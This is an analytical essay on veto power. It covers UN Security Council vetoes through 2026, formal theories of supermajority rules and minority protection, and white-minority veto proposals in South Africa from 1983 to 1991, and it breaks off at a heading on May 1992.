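SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), from a website that updates a handbook on the Council, counts 320 vetoes up to 7 April 2026. China and Russia each cast another on 17 September, and Russia cast one more on 30 October. Adding those three gives these totals:

| Permanent member | On applications to join the UN | On peace and security | Total |
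|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 51 | 107 | 158 |
| United States | 7 | 87 | 94 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| China | 2 | 21 | 23 |
| France | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| All five | 60 | 263 | 323 |

(These figures leave out two vetoes in private meetings on the choice of a secretary-general. The UN's own list, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* table, stops in September 2025 and omits two amendments that Russia vetoed that February.)

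The Soviet total includes 51 vetoes of applications for UN membership, most of them cast by 1961 in response to what the Soviet Union saw as Western efforts to keep Eastern European socialist states out (Sievers and Daws 2025, *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace*). Some countries applied several times, and each refusal added to the count.

Veto counts also depend on who was outnumbered. A government that can win the vote doesn't need a veto, so a low count is poor evidence of restraint. Until 1965 most UN members leaned toward the West, and the Soviet Union vetoed often while the United States never did. Decolonization then brought in many new members, and since its first veto in 1970 the United States has cast more vetoes than any other member, most often on behalf of Israel. France and Britain last used their vetoes in December 1989, when they joined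 the United States in blocking a condemnation of the US invasion of Panama.

### Four vetoes and what followed

Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, was a British colony where about one person in twenty was white. Its white government declared independence in 1965 to avoid majority rule. On 17 March 1970 the Council voted on a draft resolution that would have condemned Britain for not overthrowing that government by force, according to TRT World's *History of veto power*. Nine members voted for it and four abstained, but Britain and the United States vetoed it. The next day the Council passed a milder one, which told states to cut their remaining ties with Rhodesia. Britain never sent troops, and white rule lasted almost another ten years.

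Britain could at least say that the draft called on it to use its own army. France, Britain and the United States had no such argument on South Africa, where they had strong economic interests. Together they vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and its occupation of Namibia between 1974 and 1981, often arguing that sanctions would be counterproductive. They blocked three on 31 October 1977 but let the Council impose an arms embargo four days later, so the vetoes limited the pressure on South Africa without removing it. White rule there ended only in 1994, after South Africans had negotiated a settlement among themselves.

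On 22 May 2014 France asked the Council to refer Syria's civil war to the International Criminal Court. Syria had never joined the court, so the court had little hope of prosecuting crimes there without a referral. Thirteen members voted in favor, and Russia and China vetoed the draft. Russia said that a referral would prepare the ground for outside military intervention. It could point to Libya, where in 2011 the Council made a referral and then authorized force to protect civilians, and NATO's bombing helped rebels overthrow the government. But Russia was also protecting an ally it armed. In 2016 the General Assembly created a body to collect evidence for trials elsewhere, which was useful but could not try anyone. According to Security Council Report, Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria since 2011, and China joined it on ten of them.

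On 25 February 2022, Russia used its veto to protect itself. The draft resolution deplored its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, begun the day before, as aggression in violation of the Charter. SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments cast in formal Security Council* (2022) gives the vote as 11 to 1, with China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstaining. Two days later the Council referred the matter to the General Assembly under "Uniting for Peace", a 1950 procedure for getting around a deadlock. Russia couldn't veto the referral because it counted as procedural. The Assembly deplored the invasion by 141 votes to 5 and later recommended a register of the damage, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023. None of this ended the war, but a Council resolution might not have either, since someone would have had to enforce it against a nuclear power.

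On 4 June 2025 the United States vetoed a draft resolution on Israel's war in Gaza that the other 14 members supported. TRT World's *10 times the US contradicted its own rhetoric on peace and justice*, a hostile account from Turkey's state broadcaster, quotes the draft's call for an "immediate, unconditional, and permanent" ceasefire. The draft also sought the release of hostages and measures to prevent starvation. The United States said it could not support an unconditional ceasefire, and it wanted Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, to disarm. Eight days later the General Assembly demanded a ceasefire by 149 votes to 12, but it could not enforce one. On 18 September the United States vetoed another draft that the other 14 members supported, according to SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments cast in formal Security Council* (2025).

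The United States brokered a truce outside the Council in October 2025. American officials could argue that holding out for conditions had worked, although thousands of people died in Gaza in the meantime. It is hard to know what the June draft would have achieved, since the fighting continued after the United States let the Council demand a temporary ceasefire in March 2024.

### Threats and deadlines

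A permanent member often doesn't have to cast its veto, because other governments expect it and rewrite the draft or never put it forward. Diplomats call this a hidden or pocket veto. These vetoes are hard to count, since a draft usually enters the written record only when its sponsors expect it to pass. Security Council Report names Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan as places where the threat of a veto prevented meaningful action against atrocities.

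The drafting of a 2026 resolution on the Strait of Hormuz shows unusually clearly how the threat of a veto can weaken a text before the vote. Iran had closed the strait to most shipping during its war with the United States and Israel, and the Gulf states wanted the Council to authorize force to protect ships. AFP's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that the sponsors removed the authorization before the vote. According to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* (2026), they weakened the text repeatedly in the hope that Russia and China would abstain. Both still vetoed it on 7 April, when 11 members voted in favor and two abstained. The list of vetoes therefore includes the weakened draft but omits the stronger one that the sponsors had already abandoned because of the threat.

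The threat of a veto can also lead states to go to war without the Council's authorization. NATO did so in 1999, when it bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo, because its members expected Russia, and possibly China, to veto a resolution authorizing force.

Vetoes can end existing arrangements as well as prevent new ones. The Council gives many missions and expert panels a fixed term, so they close unless it renews them. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of a panel that had monitored sanctions on North Korea for 14 years. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed the renewal of a panel on Iran, although 11 members voted for it and two abstained (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026). Russia and China argued that the sanctions on Iran had expired in October 2025. Britain, which had helped to restore the sanctions, said that they still applied.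 It also accused Russia of receiving Iranian-designed drones for its war in Ukraine, so if Britain was right, the panel might have reported on Russia itself.

### What the veto protects

The original case for the veto still has some force. Japan, Germany and Italy all left the League, while none of the five permanent members has left the UN. Without a veto, the Council could order war against a major power by majority vote and might start a larger war than the one it was trying to stop, as the events of 1950 suggest. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Council over which Chinese government should hold China's seat, so it was not there to veto the Council's recommendation of military help for South Korea. By the end of that year, forces under the UN flag were fighting troops from communist China.

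This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nuclear weapons also discourage wars between great powers and the five permanent members have other reasons to stay in the UN. Nobody can know what would have happened over the past 80 years without the veto. But even a modest chance that the veto has helped to prevent such a war is a serious argument for keeping it in some form.

The argument covers only some vetoes, however. It applies most directly to a resolution that orders force against a permanent member or demands the use of that member's troops. Of the four main cases above, only the Rhodesian draft came close, but even that would have condemned Britain rather than compelled it to fight. The Ukraine draft condemned a permanent member but did not order anyone to attack it. The vetoes on Syria and Gaza protected allies of the members that cast them. By Sievers and Daws' figures, nearly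 two-thirds of the draft resolutions vetoed between 2000 and September 2025 concerned Syria or Israel and the Palestinians.

A defender of the veto can reply that great powers sometimes go to war for their allies, so a veto that protects an ally may also keep the peace. That was plausible during the Cuban missile crisis, but it is much less plausible when a resolution concerns an expert panel or a food aid convoy. If the argument justifies every veto for every ally, it can't be used to tell which resolutions are dangerous and which are merely inconvenient.

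Russia also defends the veto as a way to force compromise, and this argument has some merit. After Russia vetoed a yearlong extension of aid deliveries into Syria in July 2022, the Council agreed to a six-month extension within days. But the people who needed the food had no veto, and Russia could wait longer than they could.

In October 2026 Russia defended a veto as protecting the weak. Morocco took over most of Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony, after 1975, and the UN had kept a mission there since 1991 to monitor a ceasefire and prepare a referendum that never took place. The United States proposed to close the mission in April 2027 and to affirm that autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty was the only feasible solution (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). The Rio Times' *Russia Faces UN Assembly Over Sahara Veto* reports that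 the vote on 30 October was 11 to 1 with three abstentions. Russia's vote blocked the draft. Russia's own proposal to extend the mission for a year got only three votes, so the United States did not need its veto to defeat it.

Europa Press' *Rusia defiende su veto a la resolución de EEUU sobre el Sáhara* (2026) reports that Russia's envoy defended the veto by saying the American plan pushed aside the Sahrawis, the territory's indigenous people, and their claim to self-determination. The Sahrawis are a vulnerable group, and the veto did keep the Council from endorsing Moroccan sovereignty as the only answer. But Russia has annexed parts of Ukraine, citing votes held under occupation, so its concern for self-determination is selective at best. The Sahrawis also lost the UN mission when its mandate ran out the next day. The United States shares the blame because it opposed the extension.

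### Attempts at restraint

Article 27 of the Charter limits the veto by requiring a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, so that no government judges its own case. The rule doesn't cover votes on sanctions or force. Members followed it eight times between 1946 and 1951, but one scholar found 16 breaches between 1952 and 1990, according to Security Council Report. Governments can argue about whether a conflict is a "dispute" or merely a "situation", and which part of the Charter a draft falls under. When Russia vetoed a draft on its planned referendum in Crimea in 2014, no Council member invoked the rule in explaining its vote. The other permanent members may have worried about their own votes. UN members called for full adherence to the rule in September 2024, and in February 2025 Russia vetoed two European amendments on Ukraine.

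Two voluntary pledges date from 2015. France and Mexico proposed that permanent members give up the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 states have signed. A separate code of conduct asks every state not to vote against a "credible" draft to stop genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Britain insisted on the word "credible", which leaves each government some room to decide when the promise applies. The code has 130 signatories, including only two permanent members, France and Britain. Neither has cast a veto since 1989, so the pledges have not yet visibly prevented one.

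In April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the General Assembly decided to meet within ten working days of any veto unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. Liechtenstein led the proposal, and the United States, Britain and France co-sponsored it. A permanent member that casts a veto may speak first at the meeting but doesn't have to explain itself. Through 2025, every permanent member that cast a veto chose to speak.

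allAfrica's *L'Assemblée générale se réunit mardi pour discuter du recours au veto* counts 15 uses of this procedure before the Western Sahara debate on 10 November 2026, and notes that the Assembly cannot reverse a veto. Liechtenstein's delegate said in 2024 that a veto was no longer the end of the conversation, while Brazil's complained that many of the meetings had mostly amplified accusations, according to the United Nations' *On Heels of Two Vetoes Cast in Security Council*. There is little sign that the debates deter anyone. Permanent members vetoed 15 draft resolutions in the four and a half years before the 2022 decision and 20 in the four and a half years after it. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza probably explain much of the increase, and the debates might have discouraged a few vetoes that nobody can count.

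The Assembly has held talks since 2009 on changing the Council's structure, including whether to limit the veto, abolish it or give it to more countries. In September 2025 many states wanted an Assembly resolution to ask permanent members not to veto action against atrocities. Some of the five resisted, so the resolution's passage on this omits the word "veto" and asks members to refrain from "measures impeding action". Reform was still unfinished when the Assembly debated the Iran veto on 1 October 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

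The permanent members have accepted one change to the Council, an amendment that added four elected seats and left their veto untouched. Only one of the five supported it when the Assembly voted for it in 1963, but all five had ratified it by 1965.

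## How theorists have argued over whom a veto protects, 1952 to 2025

Unlike the UN Charter, which names the five countries that hold a veto, a supermajority rule does not name the minorities it protects. Since the 1950s, economists and political scientists have used formal models to work out which minorities those are.

### Why a supermajority rule takes sides

The mathematician Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered a group choosing between two options, x and y. Each member supports x, supports y or is indifferent. May set four conditions for a rule that turns these votes into a result:

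- **Decisiveness.** The rule always gives exactly one result, which may be a tie.
- **Anonymity.** It treats voters alike, so if two people swap votes, the result stays the same.
- **Neutrality.** It treats the options alike, so if everyone switches sides, the result switches too.
- **Positive responsiveness.** If x is tied or winning and someone moves toward x, then x wins.

May proved that only simple majority rule meets all four conditions. Suppose x and y have 40 votes each. If everyone switches sides, each option still has 40 votes, so anonymity requires the same result. Neutrality requires the opposite result, so the result must be a tie. By positive responsiveness, one more vote for x then makes x the winner, and further votes for x can't change that, so the option with more votes always wins.

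A 60-vote rule in a body of 100 breaks neutrality, the requirement that a rule treat the options alike. If 55 members support a new tax and 45 oppose it, the tax fails. If everyone switches sides, it still fails. A neutral rule could require 60 votes for either side to win, but then a vote of 55 to 45 would count as a tie, and one more vote wouldn't break it. A tie also has to lead to some outcome, and normally the existing law stays in force. A supermajority rule therefore has to favor one option, which is nearly always the status quo.

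May's theorem doesn't show that favoring the status quo is wrong. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules*, written by a defender of such rules, accepts that a departure from neutrality needs a justification but says that many justifications exist. For example, special interests push hard for government spending, so a higher threshold for spending bills may correct for their influence. People who tend to overeat similarly make food harder for themselves to get, and nobody considers that bias unfair. The theorem also doesn't show whom a supermajority rule helps, because that depends on who likes the status quo.

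### The case for near-unanimity

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the best-known formal case for high thresholds in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked what voting rule a self-interested person would choose for a new community before knowing which decisions it would face. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they argued that this person would weigh two costs.

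They call the first kind external costs, the harm a person expects from other people's decisions. These costs are highest if any one member can act for the whole group. In a town where every resident could order street repairs at public expense, each would order too many, because the neighbors would pay most of the bill. External costs fall as more people have to agree and reach zero at unanimity, when nobody can be harmed without consenting.

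Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise slowly at first as more members must agree, because the group can still replace anyone who asks for too much. They rise steeply near unanimity, because the group needs nearly everyone's consent and each member can hold out for most of the gains.

The best rule is the one with the lowest total. With invented figures for one member of a community of 100, the calculation might look like this:

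| People who must agree | External costs | Decision-making costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | $60 | $10 | $70 |
| 67 | $35 | $15 | $50 |
| 90 | $10 | $70 | $80 |
| 100 | $0 | $300 | $300 |

This person would choose a two-thirds rule. Buchanan and Tullock expected the best threshold to vary with the subject. For schools, policing and fire safety, people would accept a fairly low threshold, since going without public services also harms them. For decisions that could take away established rights, especially property, they would want something close to unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about a simple majority and thought 51 percent was not much better than 49.

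Critics have accused Buchanan of wanting to give the rich a veto. On the political science blog The Monkey Cage, *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017) replies that he never argued for a veto for every individual or for a privileged few. That is a fair reading of his model, since the time and effort of bargaining usually rule out unanimity. But the model also starts from existing rights, and a high threshold protects those rights however people came by them. On the imaginary island, it would protect everyone's property, which would do little for the tenants because they own very little.

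Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge another limit. They assume that people can't predict whether they will be on the winning side, so everyone looks for a rule that works well in general. They say that their analysis has "little relevance" for a society sharply divided by class, race or religion, if the divisions produce predictable coalitions and one coalition has a clear advantage when the constitution is written. They add that some movement between groups is enough to keep coalitions from becoming permanent. But their assumption excludes many of the societies where minorities most need protection.

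### The cost of doing nothing

In his 1969 article *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, the political scientist Douglas Rae asked how many people should have to agree before a group imposes a policy on everyone. He counted a person as losing when a law she opposes passes or a law she supports fails. If both outcomes are equally bad, and she can't predict how anyone will vote, she loses least often under majority rule.

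A group of five is enough to show why. Suppose that each member is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, whatever the others do. The chances for any one member are then:

| Votes needed | A law she opposes passes | A law she supports fails | She loses either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 15.6% | 15.6% | 31.3% |
| 4 of 5 | 3.1% | 34.4% | 37.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 0% | 46.9% | 46.9% |

Unanimity protects her from every law she opposes, but nearly half the time it denies her a law she wants. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse it is for her to get a law she opposes than to miss one she wants. In this example, a four-fifths rule is better than majority rule if the unwanted law is more than one and a half times as bad as the missed one. Unanimity is best only if it is more than four times as bad, even if bargaining takes no time or effort.

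Convicting an innocent person does more harm than acquitting a guilty one, which is why even Schwartzberg, a critic of supermajority rules, accepts them for criminal juries. But people in different positions may disagree about whether it is worse to pass a bad law or to block a good one. A landowner may have a lot to fear from a new law and little to gain, while a tenant whose children are hungry may have more to fear from the lack of one.

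Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, argued that no rule can give everyone a right of consent. Suppose a factory's smoke drifts over nearby houses, and the residents want a law against it. Passing the law imposes it on the factory's owner without his consent, while letting him block it leaves the residents breathing smoke they never agreed to. A rule that requires unanimity to change the law therefore protects only the people who accept the existing law.

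Buchanan and Tullock had considered this kind of case. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, the next chapter of their book, they count a failure to act as a cost too. They also argue, in a passage that Rae quotes, that if a factory's smoke does real damage, everyone can agree on a solution. The neighbors could pay for equipment to reduce the smoke or buy the factory, provided that organizing them costs nothing. In principle, this works when the damage is worth more than the cost of preventing it and the neighbors have the money, but it makes the victims pay. Rae objects that unanimity lets him keep "my twenty-seventh fur coat against the feeding of your sick child" unless he chooses to part with the coat. The child's parents could offer to buy the coat, but they can't afford it if they can't afford food.

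The British philosopher Brian Barry had pointed out another problem in *Political Argument* (1965). People can use a veto defensively, to stop something that would hurt them, or offensively, to get paid for their consent. Suppose that ten farmers would each gain $100 from a drainage ditch that costs $500. If they split the cost, all ten would come out ahead. But if everyone must agree, a farmer who wants the ditch as much as the others can refuse to sign unless they pay him $300. If two farmers try this, their demands total $600, more than the $500 the group stands to gain, and the ditch doesn't get built.

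Buchanan and Tullock wrote that the rewards would go to the most stubborn, and they treated this danger as a decision-making cost. That is reasonable if everyone is equally likely to hold out, but less so when the same people are always able to wait. In *The Federalist*, James Madison had warned that a minority with a veto might "extort unreasonable indulgences" in an emergency. Alexander Hamilton feared that a foreign ally could prolong a war by bribing the few legislators needed to block a peace.

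### Eight voters and a triangle

Anthony McGann, a political scientist, argued in the early 2000s that supermajority rules can hurt the very minorities they are supposed to protect. In his main example, eight voters live at the corners of a triangle, three at a, three at b and two at c. Each wants an outcome as close as possible to his or her own corner. (They might be choosing a site for a hospital.) The two voters at c are the smallest group, and how much influence they have depends on the threshold:

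| Votes needed | Groups that can pass a proposal | Position of the two voters at c |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Any two corners | As strong as the larger groups |
| 6 | a and b together | No influence |
| 7 | Only all three corners together | Can block any change but can't make one |

With five votes needed, the voters at corners a and b might agree on a site halfway between them. The voters at c can then propose a site closer to corner a, and together with the voters there they have five votes. Since the voters at b can make a counteroffer, any site can be challenged, and each corner is as useful a partner as the others.

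Raising the threshold from five votes to six takes away all of c's influence. The voters at a and b can settle on any point along the line between them, and c can't tempt either group away, because c and either group together have only five votes.

When seven votes are needed, every corner has a veto. Moving the hospital from any site inside the triangle takes it farther from at least one corner, and that corner blocks the move. This rule serves c well if the hospital is already next door, but c is stuck with the site if a and b chose it years ago under an easier rule.

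A minority may even use its veto to preserve something it dislikes. Laing and Slotznick showed in 1987 that blockers could reasonably reject a change they liked, because it might open the way to further changes that would leave them worse off than before. People in their laboratory experiment did behave this way.

### McGann's proof

McGann then proved a more general result using a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. Each person wants the worst possible outcome to be as good as it can be. For McGann, the worst outcome is a bad policy that someone can't replace by forming a coalition.

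Suppose a proposal needs q votes to pass. A voter can escape a policy if at least q − 1 other people join her in preferring some alternative. If the threshold rises to q + 1, she needs at least q others. Any coalition that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one, so raising the threshold can add to the policies she is stuck with but can't remove any. The worst policy she can be stuck with therefore stays the same or gets worse.

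By this argument, simple majority rule gives the best protection because it has the lowest workable threshold. If the threshold were half the votes or less, a group could vote to replace x with y and also to replace y with x.

The proof is correct, but it measures only the power to escape from a bad policy. A minority also wants to keep the good policies it has, and a low threshold makes those easier for others to overturn. McGann answers that majorities keep changing. Suppose three equal parties are dividing $90, and two of them take $45 each. The third can break up the coalition by offering one of them $60 and keeping $30. Parties therefore have a reason not to treat anyone too badly, since they may later need the losing party as a partner. A group that cares intensely about one issue can also trade its votes on other issues for support on that one.

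### When the same people always lose

The Dutch-born political scientist Arend Lijphart doubted that coalitions shift this way in every country. In *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977) he argued that where people vote along religious, linguistic or ethnic lines, majority rule can shut a minority out of government permanently. He recommended that the leaders of all the main communities govern together. Each community would get a proportional share of seats and public jobs, run its own affairs where possible, and hold a veto over decisions vital to it. Lijphart likened this veto to Calhoun's concurrent majority and expected communities to use it sparingly because their rivals would have one too.

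Lani Guinier, an American civil rights lawyer, made a similar argument about race in *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994). She thought a majority deserved to rule if its members changed from issue to issue, because the losers could expect a turn. If white voters and their representatives always vote together, Black representatives can win seats on a county commission and still lose every vote there. One of her remedies was cumulative voting, in which each voter has as many votes as there are seats and can give them all to one candidate. With five seats to fill, a group of just over a sixth of the voters is sure to be able to elect one member. Guinier also thought a supermajority rule could help a minority that kept losing after it had won seats.

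McGann replied that the exclusion Guinier described came largely from winner-take-all elections. He favored proportional representation, which gives parties seats in line with their votes, and majority rule inside the legislature. Guinier also liked proportional systems, but the two disagreed about whether a minority that has won its share of the seats will find coalition partners.

McGann's proof remains valid but doesn't help a minority that can never win votes from the other side. Suppose one community has 65 seats in a chamber and another has 35, and the larger one has closed the smaller one's schools. To reopen them, the minority needs 16 votes from the other side under majority rule and 31 under a 66-vote rule. If nobody on the other side will ever join it, it fails under either rule, but the 66-vote rule would have let it stop the closure in the first place. If the 65 seats instead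 belong to two rival parties, with 33 and 32, the minority can form a majority with either of them, and majority rule gives it a good chance of reopening the schools.

Lijphart and McGann differ mainly over whether members of a majority will make deals with the minority. Some evidence favors McGann. He points out that the Netherlands, Sweden, Denmark and Norway, which Lijphart admired for their consensual politics, pass ordinary laws by simple majority. Their several parties form different coalitions at different times, and the parties left out still have influence through committees. But these countries also have customs of sharing power, so the voting rule may not fully explain their consensual politics.

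Northern Ireland is strong evidence for Lijphart's argument. Unionists, most of them Protestant, formed every government there from 1921 until Britain imposed direct rule in 1972, while the mostly Catholic nationalists stayed in opposition. Israel is a more revealing case because it has the institutions McGann recommends. Its parliament decides by majority, its elections are proportional, and its governments have always been coalitions. Yet no independent Arab party joined a government until 2021, more than 70 years after the state's founding. Arab parties did gain some influence in the 1990s, when their votes helped keep Yitzhak Rabin's government in office.

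Proportional elections can therefore give a minority several possible partners, but none of them may be willing to make a deal. If parties make deals across group lines, McGann's case for majority rule is strong, and a supermajority rule mostly helps people who like the status quo. If they don't, Lijphart and Guinier have the better argument for some kind of veto, at least on matters vital to the group. Lijphart's veto belongs to a particular community, like Belgium's alarm bell, so it avoids the problem of McGann's six-vote rule.

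### Schwartzberg and her reviewers

In "Constitutionalism under Complex Majoritarianism", the last chapter of *Counting the Many* (2014), Schwartzberg argues that a minority with a veto over constitutional change is "at least as likely to be powerful as vulnerable". Constitutions often reflect the inequalities of the time they were written, and a high threshold for amendments makes those inequalities hard to remove. She also objects to supermajority rules on principle. Democracies count votes because they regard citizens' judgments as equally worthy of respect, but a supermajority rule gives more weight to the judgments of people who oppose change.

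Her argument is a good reason not to assume that a veto holder is weak, although the "at least as likely" claim is hard to test without a full count of vetoes and their users.

Under what she calls complex majoritarianism, Schwartzberg would let a bare majority amend a constitution, but only after public deliberation and a delay. For example, a legislature might have to pass an amendment twice, some time apart, before sending it to the voters or another body for approval.

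The American law professor Eric Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, replied that this plan also favors the status quo, which was her complaint about supermajority rules. He is right that a delay favors the status quo while it lasts, and that a majority may have changed its mind by the second vote. But a majority that stays united can outlast a delay, as British governments could after 1911, whereas it may never reach the 60 or 67 percent that a supermajority rule can require.

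Posner's other objection is that clubs, companies and charities almost all use supermajority rules, often to stop temporary majorities from taking advantage of everyone else. This is good evidence that people who are free to choose find such rules useful. It is weaker evidence about vulnerable minorities, because club members can usually leave and often join on roughly equal terms, and a minority shareholder may be a billionaire. These organizations fit Buchanan and Tullock's assumptions much better than a country with a permanent underclass does.

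Adrian Vermeule, another law professor, is more sympathetic in The New Republic's *The Filibuster Does Not Protect Minority Interests*. Citing McGann against Buchanan and Tullock, he concludes that the effect of a supermajority rule depends on who the minority is and what the status quo is. In practice, he says, people can usually tell in advance which group such a rule will help. He compares the argument that the rule treats everybody equally, because anyone may end up in the blocking minority, to saying that rich and poor have an equal right to sleep under the bridges of Paris.

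Vermeule thinks checks and balances, such as a second chamber, can slow a majority while insulting it less than a rule that visibly lets 41 votes beat 59. That may reduce resentment, but a less visible veto can protect the same people, as the Senate's equal representation of states protected slaveholders.

### Which limits on majorities to keep

Levitsky and Ziblatt try to separate the limits on majorities that a democracy needs from those that damage it. They would put individual liberties, including free speech, the right to vote and equality before the law, beyond a majority's reach. They would also protect the democratic process itself, because a majority could otherwise use its votes to eliminate the opposition, as Juan Perón's supporters began to do in Argentina in the 1940s. To protect both, they accept courts that can strike down laws, and constitutions that can be changed only with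 a two-thirds vote or the approval of two successive parliaments.

They would let majorities win elections and pass ordinary laws. They say that rules that obstruct this, such as the Senate filibuster or Chile's appointed senators, subvert democracy and often protect powerful interests. In their comparison with soccer, a ban on dangerous tackles protects every player, while a rule that starts one team a goal ahead would help only that team.

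This division has an advantage over the formal models because it depends on what a veto protects as well as how many votes it takes. Under it, even hereditary peers could veto the cancelling of elections, but landowners could not veto land taxes even if they were a tiny minority.

Powerful people can describe their interests as rights. Levitsky and Ziblatt criticize the US Supreme Court for striking down laws on wages and working hours in the early 20th century, but the Court often justified those rulings by citing an individual right, the freedom of contract. They admit that the list of basic rights will always be open to some dispute. People who want a veto therefore have a strong reason to get their own interests onto the list.

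The division is also hard to apply to group protections. A community whose only school in its own language closes may keep its votes, its free speech and its equality before the law. The majority should get its way if the closure is ordinary legislation, even when the community always loses, but the community should be able to block the closure if education in one's own language is a basic right. Levitsky and Ziblatt recognize that power-sharing systems protect ethnic, linguistic and religious groups, but their two protected categories don't determine which of those protections a democracy should keep.

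## White minority veto proposals in South Africa, 1983 to 1996

The National Party governed South Africa from 1948 to 1994 and built apartheid, the laws that separated people by race and kept power with the white minority. Its 1983 constitution brought two smaller minorities into Parliament but let white people overrule them. By 1991 the party had accepted that Black South Africans, about three-quarters of the population, would get the vote, but it asked for rules that would let smaller parties block the majority.

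### Three chambers, none for Black voters

The South African Government's *Republic of South Africa Constitution Act 110 of 1983* (1983) divided Parliament into a house of 178 members for white people, one of 85 for Coloured people (the official label for people of mixed descent) and one of 45 for Indians. It gave the vote to "every White person, Coloured person and Indian" and left "Black affairs" to the president. The government held that Black people belonged politically to ten "homelands", poor and scattered territories that made up about 13 percent of the country.

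Each house passed laws on its own group's schools, housing and welfare. Bills on common matters, such as defense and taxes, went to all three houses, an arrangement that resembled Calhoun's concurrent majority, but when the houses disagreed, the president could send the bill to a council of 60 members for a final decision. The white house chose 20 of them and the other two houses chose 15 between them. The president appointed the remaining 25, though opposition parties nominated 10 of those. A party that controlled the white house and the presidency could therefore count on 35 of the 60 votes. The party that controlled the white house would normally hold the presidency too, because that house chose 50 of the 88 people who elected the president.

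The Coloured and Indian houses did have a veto over changes to the main parts of the constitution, which required a majority in each of the three houses. In 1987 President P. W. Botha wanted to postpone the election due in 1989 until 1992. The party that controlled the Coloured house refused unless he repealed the law that assigned neighborhoods by race. Botha kept the law, and the election took place in 1989. The veto let a vulnerable group block the postponement but not force the repeal. Changing the rules on who could vote required the same three majorities, so the white house could also keep Black people from voting indefinitely.

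### The plan of 1991

F. W. de Klerk succeeded Botha in 1989. In February 1990 he lifted the ban on the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid, and released Nelson Mandela from prison. The National Party's *Constitutional Rule in a Participatory Democracy* (1991) set out the party's aims for the negotiations that followed. The party accepted votes for all adults and a charter of rights that courts would enforce, and it opposed "domination of any kind". It no longer defined groups by race. It argued that people form groups freely and that political parties represent them best, so the vetoes it proposed would belong to parties.

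Parliament would have two houses, and both would have to approve every bill. Parties would win seats in the first house in proportion to their votes. In the second, each region would have the same number of seats, divided equally among the parties with enough support there. If a region had 12 seats and three parties qualified, with 65, 20 and 10 percent of the vote, each would get four seats. If the other regions voted the same way, the two smaller parties would together hold two-thirds of the house with 30 percent of the vote and could block any bill. The plan also required more than a simple majority in this house for bills that affected minorities, regions or the constitution.

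The plan replaced the president with a committee of the leaders of the three largest parties. More parties would join if those three did not represent a majority of voters. The chair could rotate every year. The committee would decide everything by consensus, including the choice of ministers, so a leader with 10 percent of the vote could block one with 65 percent. Parliament could dismiss the whole committee but could not remove an individual member who refused to agree. The party cited Switzerland as its model for the rotating chair, but the Swiss cabinet can settle disagreements by majority vote.

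The party suggested that all residents elect half of each city council and that only owners, tenants with leases and ratepayers elect the other half. Another option was to take property values into account when drawing the wards. Neighborhoods could also set up their own councils to control property use, local security and perhaps schools. Apartheid laws had kept most Black people from owning land in the cities, so extra votes for property would have gone mostly to white people, even though the rules didn't mention race.

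### Permanent defeat and accumulated privilege

White people were about 13 percent of the population in 1991, and the 1996 census put them at 10.9 percent. The National Party expected most people to vote along racial lines, which would leave white voters outnumbered at every election. Its argument resembled Arend Lijphart's case for power-sharing in divided societies. De Klerk said he would use his party's power to prevent a system in which "one group would dominate another", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *S. Africa's Ruling Party Draws Fire*.

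The party's forecast was largely right. The ANC won 63 percent of the vote in 1994 and kept its majority until 2024, when it formed a coalition that included the Democratic Alliance, the party most white voters support. White voters therefore did find a partner without a veto, but only after 30 years.

The ANC replied that the plan would "retain the accumulated privileges of apartheid" (Dixon, 1991, *De Klerk's plan to entrench privilege*). White farmers owned most of the country's farmland, and the government spent several times as much on a white child's schooling as on a Black child's. A majority would have to pass laws to change this, and the plan gave the people who benefited from the status quo several chances to block them.

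The National Party's record also gave the ANC reason to doubt the party's concern for minorities. South Africa's first constitution had protected the Coloured vote in the Cape by requiring a two-thirds majority of both houses, sitting together, to remove it. In 1955 the National Party got around that rule by enlarging the Senate from 48 members to 89 and filling it with supporters. The next year it took Coloured voters in the Cape off the common roll.

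White South Africans had good reason to want protection for their languages, churches and personal safety, but the charter of rights could have covered those. The plan's vetoes applied to every law and every executive decision. That made the plan a captured veto by design, because it was presented as protection for minorities in general but would have protected a wealthy one on nearly everything. Sheila Camerer of the National Party's constitutional committee was franker about the stakes. When the ANC offered a two-thirds rule for the new constitution and 75 percent for its bill of rights, she said, according to the southern African research center SARDC, "That would be giving in and handing over power."

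### The deadlock of May 1992

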